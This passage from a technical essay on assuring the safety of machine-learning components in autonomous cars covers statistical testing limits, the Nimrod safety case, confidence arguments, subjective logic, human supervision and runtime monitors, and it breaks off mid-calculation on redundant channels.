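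Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and others developed, needs only a partial prior. An assessor might be 90 per cent sure that the car meets its design goal and have no view beyond that. Many complete priors fit this belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

Let *θ* be the assessor's prior confidence that the failure rate is no worse than the design goal *ε*, and let *p* be the rate the developers want to claim, which is higher than *ε*. For a failure-free test, the worst prior puts probability *θ* exactly on *ε* and the rest just above *p*. To reach confidence *c*, the car needs a failure-free distance of about

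*n* = ln[*c*(1 − *θ*) ÷ ((1 − *c*)*θ*)] ÷ (*p* − *ε*)

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to fatal accidents in the United States, where human drivers had about 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Under the ordinary rule, a car needs 275 million miles without a fatality to support a claim that it is as safe as human drivers. Using this method, an assessor who is already 90 per cent sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10 per cent sure needs 476 million. The same beliefs would change the 11.5 million km in the collision example to 2.9 million and 20 million respectively. The two methods require about the same distance when the assessor starts at even odds.

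The saving is less impressive than it looks, because the assessor in the favourable case starts at 90 per cent confidence and only has to reach 95. Had the assessor started at 95 per cent, the formula would require no driving at all. The argument therefore depends on what justifies the initial 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety systems that don't use machine learning, which engineers can verify in conventional ways, together with the record of similar systems. This is reasonable for a car that has such systems. If the car's safety depends entirely on a learned detector, it's hard to see what would justify so much confidence in advance.

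After one fatality, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 1.15 billion miles to claim a rate of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles. The conservative method needs 3.88 billion, even with 90 per cent prior confidence that the car is at least as good as the goal. That prior allows that the car might be almost perfect. An almost perfect car would practically never kill anyone, so a single death is strong evidence for the other possibility, that the car is worse than claimed.

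The method is less demanding after an update than the ordinary rule. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further driving to support the same claim. If the assessor is 99 per cent certain, it needs about 19 million miles, and at 80 per cent, about 170 million. But retraining a network can easily make it better on average and worse in some situations, so even 99 per cent certainty requires good evidence.

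Salako and Muhammad show that a method with "conservative" in its name can be too optimistic. They consider a monitor that either lets the car carry out its plan or intervenes, so it can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. In their example, which uses illustrative numbers and no field data, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. If the log records which kind of mistake it was, restoring 95 per cent confidence requires about 10 trillion further correct decisions. If it doesn't, the calculation gives only about a thousandth of that number. At ten decisions a second, one car would take more than 30,000 years to make 10 trillion decisions. With weaker prior knowledge about the two kinds of mistake, no amount of further evidence is enough.

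They also relax the assumption of independence, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) had done for software tests in general. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, a longer record without failures first raises the worst-case confidence and then lowers it towards zero, because a very long run without failures may only mean that conditions stayed easy.

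### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory uses more of the driving data by counting near misses as well as collisions. Engineers first used it to work out what forces a structure must withstand. For example, they can use ten years of sea-level records to estimate the highest level to expect in a century, and build a sea wall to match.

To apply this to cars, developers need a number that measures how close each situation came to a collision. One such number is the braking a car needs to avoid a collision, as a share of the hardest braking it can manage. At 1, the driver can no longer avoid the collision by braking. The developers choose a high threshold *u*, record every near miss that exceeds it, and fit a curve to the excesses. The estimated chance that a near miss above *u* goes all the way to 1 is

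(1 + *ξ*(1 − *u*) ÷ *σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

where *σ* describes how large the excesses typically are and *ξ* describes how quickly the most extreme ones thin out. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(1 − *u*)/*σ*). Multiplying this chance by the number of near misses per kilometre gives a collision rate, even if the cars never hit anything.

The evidence for the method is encouraging but narrow. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson used 250,000 km of driving, all by human drivers, and got a reasonable match with crash statistics for rear-end collisions. That distance is about 2% of the 11.5 million km above. The result also depended on the analyst's choices. Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, reports that a measure of when a collision becomes unavoidable worked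 better than one based on the collision itself, such as the time left before it. Fitting the curve to only a few of the most extreme events made the test drivers appear much safer than average. They may have been safer, since they were trained, but a developer would also have an interest in reaching that conclusion.

The extrapolation can be very sensitive to *ξ*. Suppose the cars record 100 near misses above a threshold of 0.5 in 250,000 km, with an average excess of 0.06. If *ξ* is 0, the estimate is one collision per 10 million km. If the average excess stays the same but *ξ* is 0.1, the estimate is one per 1.8 million km, and if *ξ* is −0.1, it is one per 3.6 billion km. With only 100 near misses, an error of 0.1 in *ξ* is common. The estimate therefore needs a confidence interval, which may be too wide to show whether the car meets its target.

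More recent work uses data from cars with automated functions. Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, estimate the mean time between failures, with confidence intervals, from field data on Volvo cars. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) fits similar models to near misses in sensor data from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes studies of this kind covering six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. These studies estimate the crash risk of a stretch of road, not the failure rate of the car's software. In *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025), *ξ* varied between intersections, so a single curve fitted to near misses from different places may not suit any of them.

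A more basic objection for learned components is that the method assumes collisions are more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible for a driver who follows too closely, because the gap is sometimes small and occasionally too small. But a car whose detector fails to see a pedestrian may go from an apparently calm drive to a collision without a near miss first. If the same detector supplies the data on near misses, the log will omit the ones it failed to see. Similarly, a car that drives through a stop sign at an empty junction needs no emergency braking, so a measure based on emergency braking would not register the failure. Developers need separate sensors or human reviewers to find such cases.

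### Simulation and sampled scenarios

Simulated driving is inexpensive, and a simulator can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times with small changes. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2020 that Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Under the failure-free rule, 10 billion miles would be more than enough to support a claim about deaths, but the claim would apply only to the simulator.

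The argument therefore needs a separate claim that the simulator is realistic enough for this software. Cameras and other sensors are difficult to model, according to Åsljung, and this matters a lot when the component under test interprets images. Developers can check the simulator by recording real drives, rebuilding the same scenes, and running the same software on both. They should compare the results scene by scene, because averages can match by coincidence. A detector might find 95 per cent of signs both on the road and in the simulator but miss different ones in each.

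The failure-free rule limits what such checks can show. If the software behaves the same way in 1,000 pairs of real and simulated scenes, the developers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it behaves differently in fewer than 0.3 per cent of such pairs. That is useful, but much weaker than a claim of one failure in millions of kilometres. The developers also can't rebuild scenes that nobody has recorded. To show that the cars encounter dangerous situations missing from the simulator less than once per 3.85 million km, they would need another 11.5 million km of real driving without encountering one.

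Scenario-based testing concentrates on difficult situations, in simulation or on a test track. The overall collision rate is the sum, over all scenarios, of how often each one occurs multiplied by the chance of a collision when it does. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once per 100,000 km, and the developers allow this scenario one collision per 38.5 million km, a tenth of the overall target rate. The car may hit the child in at most one of 385 such events. About 1,150 test runs without a collision would support that claim, whereas ordinary driving would take 115 million km to produce that many events.

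The saving depends on knowing how often the scenario occurs and on test runs that vary the way real events do. The list of scenarios must also be complete enough, the same assumption made about the hazard log in the stamping-press example. A test track is useful for extreme cases, but Åsljung notes that it often isn't obvious which case is worst for an autonomous car.

With importance sampling, developers test rare conditions more often than they occur and then weight the results to correct for it. If one real drive in 1,000 has thick fog but half the simulated drives do, each failure in fog counts as 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.002 of a failure. If fog is actually three times as common as the developers assumed, their estimate of failures in fog will be a third of what it should be. If they never sample the conditions in which the detector fails, the estimate will be precise but too low. Salako and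 Muhammad cite an argument by Zhao and others that scenario-based testing needs a stronger statistical basis for deciding when to stop, estimating how much risk remains and judging whether the simulation is realistic.

### Which claims can rest on testing alone

The failure-free rule gives very different answers for the different claims in a safety case.

| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Exposure needed without a failure | Can testing support it alone? |
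|---|---|---|
| The car misses fewer than one stop sign in 200 | About 600 signs | Yes |
| Fewer than one failure per 1,000 miles | 3,000 miles | Yes |
| Fewer than one collision per 3.85 million km | 11.5 million km | Only with a large fleet and software that stays the same |
| Fewer fatal accidents than human drivers | 275 million miles | Not before the car goes on sale, for most developers |
| A hundredth of the human rate of fatal accidents | 27.5 billion miles | No |
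| Fewer than one accident per billion hours | 3 billion hours | No |

The last figure is the kind of target used for airliners. According to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, flying before certification added almost nothing to the confidence people already had in such a claim. Slower machines in restricted places have targets that are easier to meet. For a farm or factory vehicle that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles, Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor with strong prior confidence needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles.

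For the claims in the lower rows, most of the support has to come from the design. For instance, an independent backup like the one at Sizewell B can lower the reliability that testing has to show for each part. Developers should then present the test mileage as a check on the design argument. A million kilometres without a collision can't establish a rate of one per 3.85 million kilometres, but a car that collided ten times as often as that would complete the distance without a collision only about 7 per cent of the time.

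## Recording and weighing doubt about the evidence

An argument from the design depends on the judgement of the people who write it. They usually want a regulator to approve the system, so they may notice evidence in its favour and overlook evidence against it. The main criticism of safety cases is that they are prone to this confirmation bias.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, who had earlier led the official inquiry into the accident, *The Nimrod Review*, explains in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe.

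The aircraft already had a safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third, and another defence company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. According to the review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, analysts had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". The fire hazard that destroyed XV230, number H73 in the log, was one of these.

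Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that the Nimrod's safety case became a "tick-box" exercise. He blamed a general assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record is evidence only about the aircraft as it was during those years. Engineers had modified the Nimrod for air-to-air refuelling, and the review names that modification, along with the hot duct, as a catastrophic fire risk.

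The review also concluded that a competent safety case would have found these risks and prevented the loss, so it is an odd source for a general attack on safety cases. Haddon-Cave condemned the way people had produced this particular safety case. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* overstates his findings when it claims that the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the crash.

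### Leveson's objections

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) that the task of showing a system is safe leads people to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret unclear evidence the same way. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could cause harm, which is the purpose of hazard analysis. Hawkins, in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, points out that her objections resemble Haddon-Cave's. Both criticise confirmation bias, safety cases written after the design is finished, and safety cases that exist mainly as paperwork.

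Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the premise that authors only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and cites research showing that producing a safety case without confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

It is less clear that other kinds of regulation do better. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knows companies that submit the same arguments for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases, and sees no systematic bias where safety cases are required. This is one engineer's impression, and people are poor judges of bias in their own profession. But the contributor also has a good counterexample in IEC 61508, a prescriptive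 standard for electronic safety systems. It allows developers to reuse old software as "proven in use" under requirements the contributor considers weak. Developers who want to reuse the software have an incentive to conclude that its record meets those requirements.

One proposed remedy was to replace the safety case with a "risk case" that would focus on the dangers. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected this idea. Other methods keep the safety case and include doubts in it.

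### Confidence arguments

A safety argument becomes confusing when it mixes reasons why the system is safe with reasons to trust the evidence. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon proposed separating them. The main diagram covers only hazards and their controls. Wherever the reader has to accept something in the diagram, the author marks an **assurance claim point**, a small black square on the arrow, and attaches a separate confidence argument to it. The Safety-Critical Systems Club added this notation to version 3 of its GSN standard.

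An assurance claim point can sit on any of three kinds of arrow. For the stop-sign detector, they might look like this:

| Arrow | What the main diagram asks the reader to accept | What the confidence argument has to show |
|---|---|---|
| From a claim to its evidence | The test report is trustworthy | The assurance team tested the same version of the model that is in the car, on images from journeys absent from the training data |
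| From a claim to its sub-claims | Good results in rain, fog and glare add up to good results on the road | No other condition affects the detector badly enough to matter |
| From a claim to its context | The operating domain is described correctly | Customers will drive on the kinds of road in the description |

The middle row is the hardest to argue, and it is the step people most often leave without comment in ordinary diagrams. A reviewer who finds an empty square on that arrow at least knows what to ask about.

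Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon use the term "assurance deficit" for a gap in the reader's grounds for confidence. The safety case's author must close each deficit or explain why it is tolerable. For example, nobody may have checked the detector in falling snow. The developers could collect snowy images, or keep the car off the road in snow and explain how it will recognise snow.

Separating the confidence argument from the safety argument does little to reduce bias if the same person writes both. An engineer who was too ready to believe a test report will probably find reasons to trust it. The process also has no natural end, since a sceptic can ask for grounds to trust the confidence argument too. In practice, engineers stop when they reach something routine, such as the calibration certificate of a measuring instrument. Machine learning data sets have few such certificates, so their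 confidence arguments tend to be longer.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Version 3 of the GSN standard includes a dialectic extension that lets a reviewer who thinks a step is wrong record that in the argument itself. The reviewer adds a challenge to a claim, a piece of evidence or the arrow between them, and can support the challenge with its own argument and evidence. If the challenge succeeds, the author marks the element as defeated and has to repair the case. If it fails, the challenge and its answer stay in the diagram for the next reviewer to see.

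A reviewer could dispute the claim about the stop-sign detector directly: "The detector missed a road worker's hand-held sign in the June trial." The reviewer could dispute the evidence: "Some of the test labels are wrong." Or the reviewer could accept that the evidence is accurate but dispute the inference from it to the claim: "Every test image comes from a dry summer." This last kind of defeater is the easiest to overlook because everything in the test report is true.

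Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby build a method around defeaters in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Authors and reviewers turn each doubt into an explicit defeater and investigate it. They may refute it, or change the system or the argument so that it no longer applies. If they decide that the defeater is correct but the remaining risk is small enough to accept, they keep it in the safety case as a residual doubt, along with their reasons for accepting the risk. The argument is good enough when the investigators are confident that no doubt they have missed would change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby take this standard, called indefeasibility, from the philosophy of knowledge.

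They also want the steps between claims to be deductive wherever possible, so that the sub-claims guarantee the claim above them. This moves the doubt down to the evidence or into explicit side conditions, as in the stamping-press argument.

For the evidence itself, they ask how well it separates the claim from its opposite. One measure they discuss is

weight of evidence = log [*P*(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ *P*(evidence if the claim is false)]

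Suppose a good detector passes an easy test 99.9 per cent of the time and a bad one passes it 95 per cent of the time. Someone who started out 50 per cent sure that the detector was good should be only 51 per cent sure after a pass. On a harder test, which a good detector passes 90 per cent of the time and a bad one 10 per cent, a pass raises the figure to 90 per cent. A developer who wants the project to go smoothly will prefer the easy test, but the formula shows why a reviewer should ask for the hard one. The formula is probably also the most direct answer to Leveson's complaint, because under it a pass counts as evidence only if the system could have failed the test.

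Counting defeaters is an unreliable way to measure progress. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, describe a method by Goodenough and colleagues in which an argument with five defeaters, three of them eliminated, has a confidence of 3/5. They stress that this doesn't mean 60 per cent. The score also depends on how the argument's writers divide up their doubts. If they split an eliminated defeater into three smaller ones, the score rises to 5/7 although nobody has learned anything. And the score doesn't reflect defeaters that nobody has thought of, such as the Nimrod's hot duct that people overlooked when they assumed the aircraft was safe.

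### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A probability of 50 per cent can mean that a coin has come up heads in half of 10,000 tosses, or that nobody has any idea. **Subjective logic**, a formalism that Audun Jøsang developed, separates these situations. An opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1: belief *b* that it is true, disbelief *d* that it is false, and uncertainty *u*, the part that the evidence doesn't commit either way. Herd and Burton calculate them from *r* observations in favour and *s* against:

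*b* = *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

*d* = *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

*u* = 2 ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

With no observations, the uncertainty *u* is 1. After eight successes and no failures, the belief *b* is 0.8 and *u* is 0.2. To get a single estimate, the assessor normally splits the uncertainty equally between belief and disbelief, which gives *b* + *u*/2, or 0.9 here.

A test result's reliability depends on its data, so Herd and Burton apply **trust discounting**. If *t* is the belief that the data are sound, the assessor multiplies both the belief *b* and the disbelief *d* by *t* and adds the remainder to the uncertainty *u*. Doubtful data therefore make the result less certain without counting as evidence of failure.

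Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use the method to judge whether a component meets a safety requirement. In their example, the component must reach a recall of 98 per cent. It passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, which gives a measured recall of 99.5 per cent. Treating the tests as independent gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 99.43 to 99.57 per cent, so the component seems to meet the requirement comfortably.

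One reason for doubt is that the developers checked 1,000 of the labels and found three wrong. Another is that the evidence that the images represent the operating domain is a figure of 99.5 per cent, which the data supplier gave without explaining where it came from. Since the supplier gave no sample size, a cautious assessor can choose the most uncertain opinion that still gives an estimate of 99.5 per cent. That opinion has a belief of 0.99, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.01.

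| Opinion | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, from the raw counts | 0.99495 | 0.00500 | 0.00005 | 99.50% |
| The labels are correct | 0.99501 | 0.00299 | 0.00200 | 99.60% |
| The images are representative | 0.99000 | 0 | 0.01000 | 99.50% |
| Recall, after discounting for both doubts | 0.98009 | 0.00493 | 0.01499 | 98.76% |

The estimate of 98.76 per cent is still above the target, but the uncertainty is now 300 times larger. Under the same formulas, the final opinion corresponds to about 131 passes and less than one failure. The developers tested 40,000 images, but after discounting, their evidence is equivalent to testing 132. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 96.3 to 99.9 per cent. Because its lower bound is well below the target, the assessor can't conclude that the component meets its requirement.

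The developers can also use this calculation to decide what to do next. About two-thirds of the uncertainty comes from the supplier's figure and most of the rest from the labels. The limited number of tests contributes almost nothing, so another 40,000 images from the same source would be a waste of money. If every label were known to be correct, the lower bound would rise only to about 97.2 per cent. If the developers could show beyond doubt that the images are representative, it would rise to about 98.2 per cent and the component would pass, despite the doubts about the labels.

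### The dispute over numerical confidence

The same facts can lead to a different verdict if labelling errors are treated more simply. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) proposes assuming that every wrong label hides a real failure. Adding 0.3 per cent for the labels to the 0.5 per cent of measured failures gives a recall of 99.2 per cent. If the supplier's figure means that 0.5 per cent of real situations are missing from the data, and the component fails in all of them, the recall drops to 98.7 per cent. Even with a labelling error rate of 0.9 per cent, about the highest compatible with three errors in 1,000, the recall is 98.1 per cent and the component passes.

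The two estimates are almost identical, at 98.7 and 98.76 per cent. The verdicts differ because trust discounting counts 40,000 tests as only 132, and it is hard to see why 1.5 per cent of uncertainty about the data should reduce the number so much. The simpler method, however, assumes that the supplier's figure for representativeness is correct. If nobody knows how the supplier measured it, both calculations start from a number with no clear meaning, and the developers should find out what it means before they choose a formula.

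The structure of the calculation also needs justifying. In Herd and Burton's experiment, a network found 470 of 480 construction signs in a German data set. The lower bound on its recall was 95.6 per cent from the counts and 94 per cent after they discounted for poor calibration. The bound fell to 70 per cent with an assumed data coverage of 90 per cent. The discount for coverage makes sense, because the network can fail in conditions that the data leave out. The discount for calibration is harder to defend, because the count already includes any sign the network misclassified, and a misleading confidence score doesn't add another miss. Mistakes in the arithmetic are also easy to overlook. Herd and Burton's formula gives an uncertainty of about 0.004 for their calibration result, but they print 0.0002.

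Graydon and Holloway were worried about problems like these. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, they reviewed a range of proposals for calculating confidence and showed that the techniques can give implausible results. They also criticised the usual evidence for such techniques as weak. Proponents usually present an example in which the answer looks plausible, and seldom run a controlled experiment or test their method on historical cases.

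Reasonable-looking rules for combining confidence values can give misleading results. Suppose an argument covers 20 hazards, with a confidence of 0.99 for 19 of them and zero for the last. Averaging the values gives 0.94, which sounds reassuring even though one hazard is completely uncontrolled. Multiplying them gives zero, which is better here. But if an argument has 100 independent sub-claims at 0.99 each, multiplication gives 0.37, and an author can raise that score by merging sub-claims and explaining less.

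*Safe AI* (2022) concludes that engineers have no plausible justification for relying on these techniques without strong evidence that the results are trustworthy, and it presents explicit verbal confidence arguments as the alternative. But nobody has shown that verbal arguments lead to better decisions either. "High confidence" may hide the same unsupported judgement as 0.99, and a reader can't test how much the conclusion depends on it.

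Supporters of quantifying confidence claim less for it than critics sometimes suggest. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) turns every element of an argument into an opinion in subjective logic, and every connection into an operation on opinions. The main benefits it claims are that users can trace confidence in the top claim back to the evidence, find weak links and see the effect of new evidence. It concedes that more complex arguments require people to supply more judgements. Those judgements can be rather loose. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) starts from exact counts for a detector that found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106, then adds an amount of uncertainty chosen by the assessor, because little may be known about the quality of the data set.

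Bloomfield and Rushby sensibly want the argument to be logically sound, with its defeaters dealt with, before anyone attaches probabilities to it. Developers can then use the probabilities to decide which doubt to investigate first, and for that purpose it usually doesn't matter whether the lower bound is 96.3 or 97 per cent. The probabilities are much less suitable as a pass mark, because if a regulator accepted any argument that scored above 0.98, developers would soon submit many that scored just above it.

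### Whether reviewers find the flaws

All of these methods depend on somebody noticing what is wrong, and there is some evidence that careful readers can. Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease surveyed real safety arguments for *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006) and used the fallacious reasoning they found to build a catalogue of fallacies for other reviewers. Their survey can't show how many flaws they missed.

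The Nimrod is a discouraging example because its safety case had an independent adviser and the unfinished hazards were visible in the log, without any special notation. Someone had to read the log, ask why so many entries were incomplete, and have enough authority to delay the project until the answer was satisfactory.

Engineers haven't established whether safety cases are effective, but Habli and colleagues observe that the same is true of most safety activities. A company could still measure how well its own reviewers find flaws by planting ten realistic ones in a copy of a safety case, such as a test report for the wrong version of the model or a claim about rain supported only by images with synthetic rain. If the reviewers find six, they probably miss many of the real flaws too. The test would overestimate the reviewers' ability if the planted flaws were easier to spot than real ones,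 and it can only include kinds of flaw that somebody has already thought of.

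## Designs that limit what the AI component is trusted for

It is safer to design the system so that less depends on the evidence about an AI component, because reviewers will miss some flaws in that evidence. A claim that a detector misses fewer than one stop sign in 200 is much easier to test than a claim that the car hardly ever collides. If something else reliably stops the car when the detector fails, the developers may only need to support the easier claim about the detector.

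Adelard describes three ways to justify a component that will sometimes be wrong. Developers can argue that the system tolerates the errors, that other parts of the system prevent them from causing harm, or that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) because the AI prevents something worse. The ALARP argument requires detailed evidence about the AI, because developers must weigh the harm it causes against the harm it prevents. The other two arguments can require much less evidence about the AI, depending on the design.

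### Advice to a person who decides

An AI component that only gives advice does no harm until somebody acts on the advice. The safety case therefore has to show that people make safe decisions when they have the advice, even if a qualified person checks the component's output. Tests of the component alone can't establish that.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The very experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Among the inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80 to 20 per cent. If a safety case assumed that very experienced radiologists were 82 per cent accurate regardless of the suggestion, it would underestimate their error rate on wrong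 suggestions by a factor of three, at 18 per cent instead of 54 per cent.

An AI's advice is much safer to use when checking an answer is easier than finding one. Adelard gives the example of an AI system that generates engineering designs and conventional software that evaluates them. Most of the designs can be bad, as long as the evaluation reliably picks out a good one. There is no such check when an AI reads mammograms, so its error rate still matters a great deal. Adelard also warns that some wrong outputs are plausible enough to be hard to tell from right ones.

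### A person who supervises

Supervising a system is harder than taking its advice, because the system acts by itself and the person has to notice an error, understand it and intervene in time. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* that developers of assisted systems assume a human operator will close the remaining safety gaps, but that an operator can't deal with all of them.

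Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had drivers supervise highly reliable automation on a test track for 30 minutes. Then the car ahead changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed into the object while looking at it. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented these crashes. Many drivers apparently expected the car to avoid the object.

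If supervisors fail 28 per cent of the time, they reduce collisions by a factor of less than four, so safety still depends almost entirely on the AI. The percentage may be different on public roads, where drivers have more reason to worry. But the result is a reason not to treat even an attentive driver as a reliable backup, and some drivers, like Uber's operator in Tempe, are inattentive.

A supervisor's working conditions affect how well they detect automation failures. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) compared automation of constant reliability with automation whose reliability varied, in a flight simulation where people supervised the automation while doing two manual tasks. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant kind were much worse at detecting its failures. When supervision was their only task, people detected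 failures well. So a supervisor with no other tasks is a better safeguard, though half an hour in a laboratory is weak evidence about how people perform on an uneventful night shift.

Adelard distinguishes three degrees of human control: the AI acts only on request, a person must approve its key decisions, or it acts freely while a person watches and steps in when necessary. For each, the safety case needs evidence from the people who will do the job, including how they handle failures that occur without warning after a long quiet period. It also has to explain what happens if nobody responds. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away from the road. In the paper's simplified example of such a system, the car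 asks the driver to take over when it reaches its limits and stops in its lane if the driver doesn't respond.

### An AI component bounded by a monitor

A monitor checks the AI component or its surroundings and can force a safe response. It usually can't determine the right output. If a simple device could recognise every stop sign, developers would install it instead of a neural network. The monitor therefore has to solve an easier problem, such as determining whether the car can still stop before it reaches the object ahead, without identifying the object.

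Adelard groups monitors by what they measure:

- An **environment monitor** checks that the system is within its operating domain, for instance by measuring fog. This works for conditions that a sensor can measure. But the limits of a learned component also depend on its training data, and Adelard advises against relying heavily on current methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs.
- A **health monitor** checks the component's internal state, often through its confidence score. The score comes from the same network as the output, so both may be wrong for the same reason.
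- A **behaviour monitor** checks the output against fixed limits. It can block a command to accelerate towards a stationary lorry. It can't detect a missed stop sign, because the detector's output is then the same as on a road with no sign.

To catch a missed stop sign, the monitor needs other information, such as a map of stop signs, but the map won't include a sign held by a road worker.

Adding a monitor appears to greatly reduce the testing needed. In an invented example, a car's AI component makes a dangerous error on 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions on which the car must respond correctly), and the monitor misses 1 in 10,000. If they fail independently, both fail on 1 in 10 million demands. About 3,000 demands without an error would show with 95 per cent confidence that the AI component's error rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000, whereas testing the whole system directly would take 30 million.

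Without independence, the calculation is

*P*(both fail) = *P*(AI error) × *P*(monitor miss, given an AI error)

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is the monitor's average over all demands, and its miss rate may be higher when the AI is wrong. Suppose 1 in 100 demands occurs in thick fog, and these demands account for half of the AI's errors and nine-tenths of the monitor's misses. The overall averages are unchanged, but in fog the AI makes an error on 5 per cent of demands and the monitor misses 0.9 per cent. Even if they fail independently within the fog, both fail together on about 1 in 220,000 of all demands, 45 times as often as in the original calculation. In the worst case, every miss by the monitor coincides with an AI error, and both fail on 1 in 10,000 demands.

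Testing the monitor in ordinary driving takes as many demands as testing the whole system, because the monitor's ability to catch AI errors is tested only when the AI makes one. To show that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 AI errors, the developers need about 30,000 errors without a miss. At one error per 1,000 demands, that takes 30 million demands. They can inject artificial errors instead, but then they have to show that these resemble real ones. Arguing from the monitor's design is usually better. A monitor that has its own sensor and no learned parts may be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods.

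Adler and Kläs, in an article for KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, argue that autonomous systems that do complex tasks in complex surroundings need protective layers that themselves contain AI. Developers then need the same kinds of evidence for that layer as for the component it protects, and a reason to believe that the two won't fail in the same situations.

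### Monitors that stop the system too often

A monitor could prevent collisions by keeping the car parked, but the car would then be useless. Adelard therefore distinguishes the region of operation that is safe from the region in which the AI component does its job well, and wants normal operation to stay within both. Strict limits make a monitor easier to verify but reduce the benefits of using AI.

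Suppose the monitor in the invented example also intervenes needlessly on 1 in 100 demands. In 1,000 demands, it would stop the car needlessly about ten times and correctly once. Drivers would soon want to switch it off, so developers may be tempted to make it slower to act, much as Uber delayed its car's braking.

Werling and colleagues meet this problem in a simulated example. Their software brakes late mainly because it waits for a detection to persist. They keep this wait because without it the car would brake for objects that aren't there. To reduce the danger in the situation they are studying, they limit how much faster the car may go than the traffic in the neighbouring lanes. They don't lower its top speed, because drivers could then use the system much less often. A safety case for a monitor therefore needs limits on both missed and needless interventions, and the evidence for both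 has to come from the same settings so that developers can't test a sensitive version for misses and then sell a less sensitive one.

### Redundant channels

Another option is to use several channels that do the same job in different ways. In two-out-of-three voting, a car brakes if at least two of its three channels detect an obstacle. A miss by one channel doesn't prevent braking, and a false detection by one channel doesn't cause it. If each channel misses an obstacle with probability *p*, independently of the others, the system misses it with probability

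3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³ ≈ 3*p*²

As another invented example, suppose the system is allowed to fail on at most one demand in a million. Each channel then needs a *p* of about 0.00058, or 1 in 1,700. Showing that one channel meets this level takes about 5,200 demands without a failure, and the developers can test all three channels on the same demands. Testing the complete system directly would take 3 million demands without a failure.

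Now suppose that 10 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables all three. Engineers call these common-cause failures. The system fails with probability

0.1*p* + 3(0.9*p*)² ≈ 0.0000585

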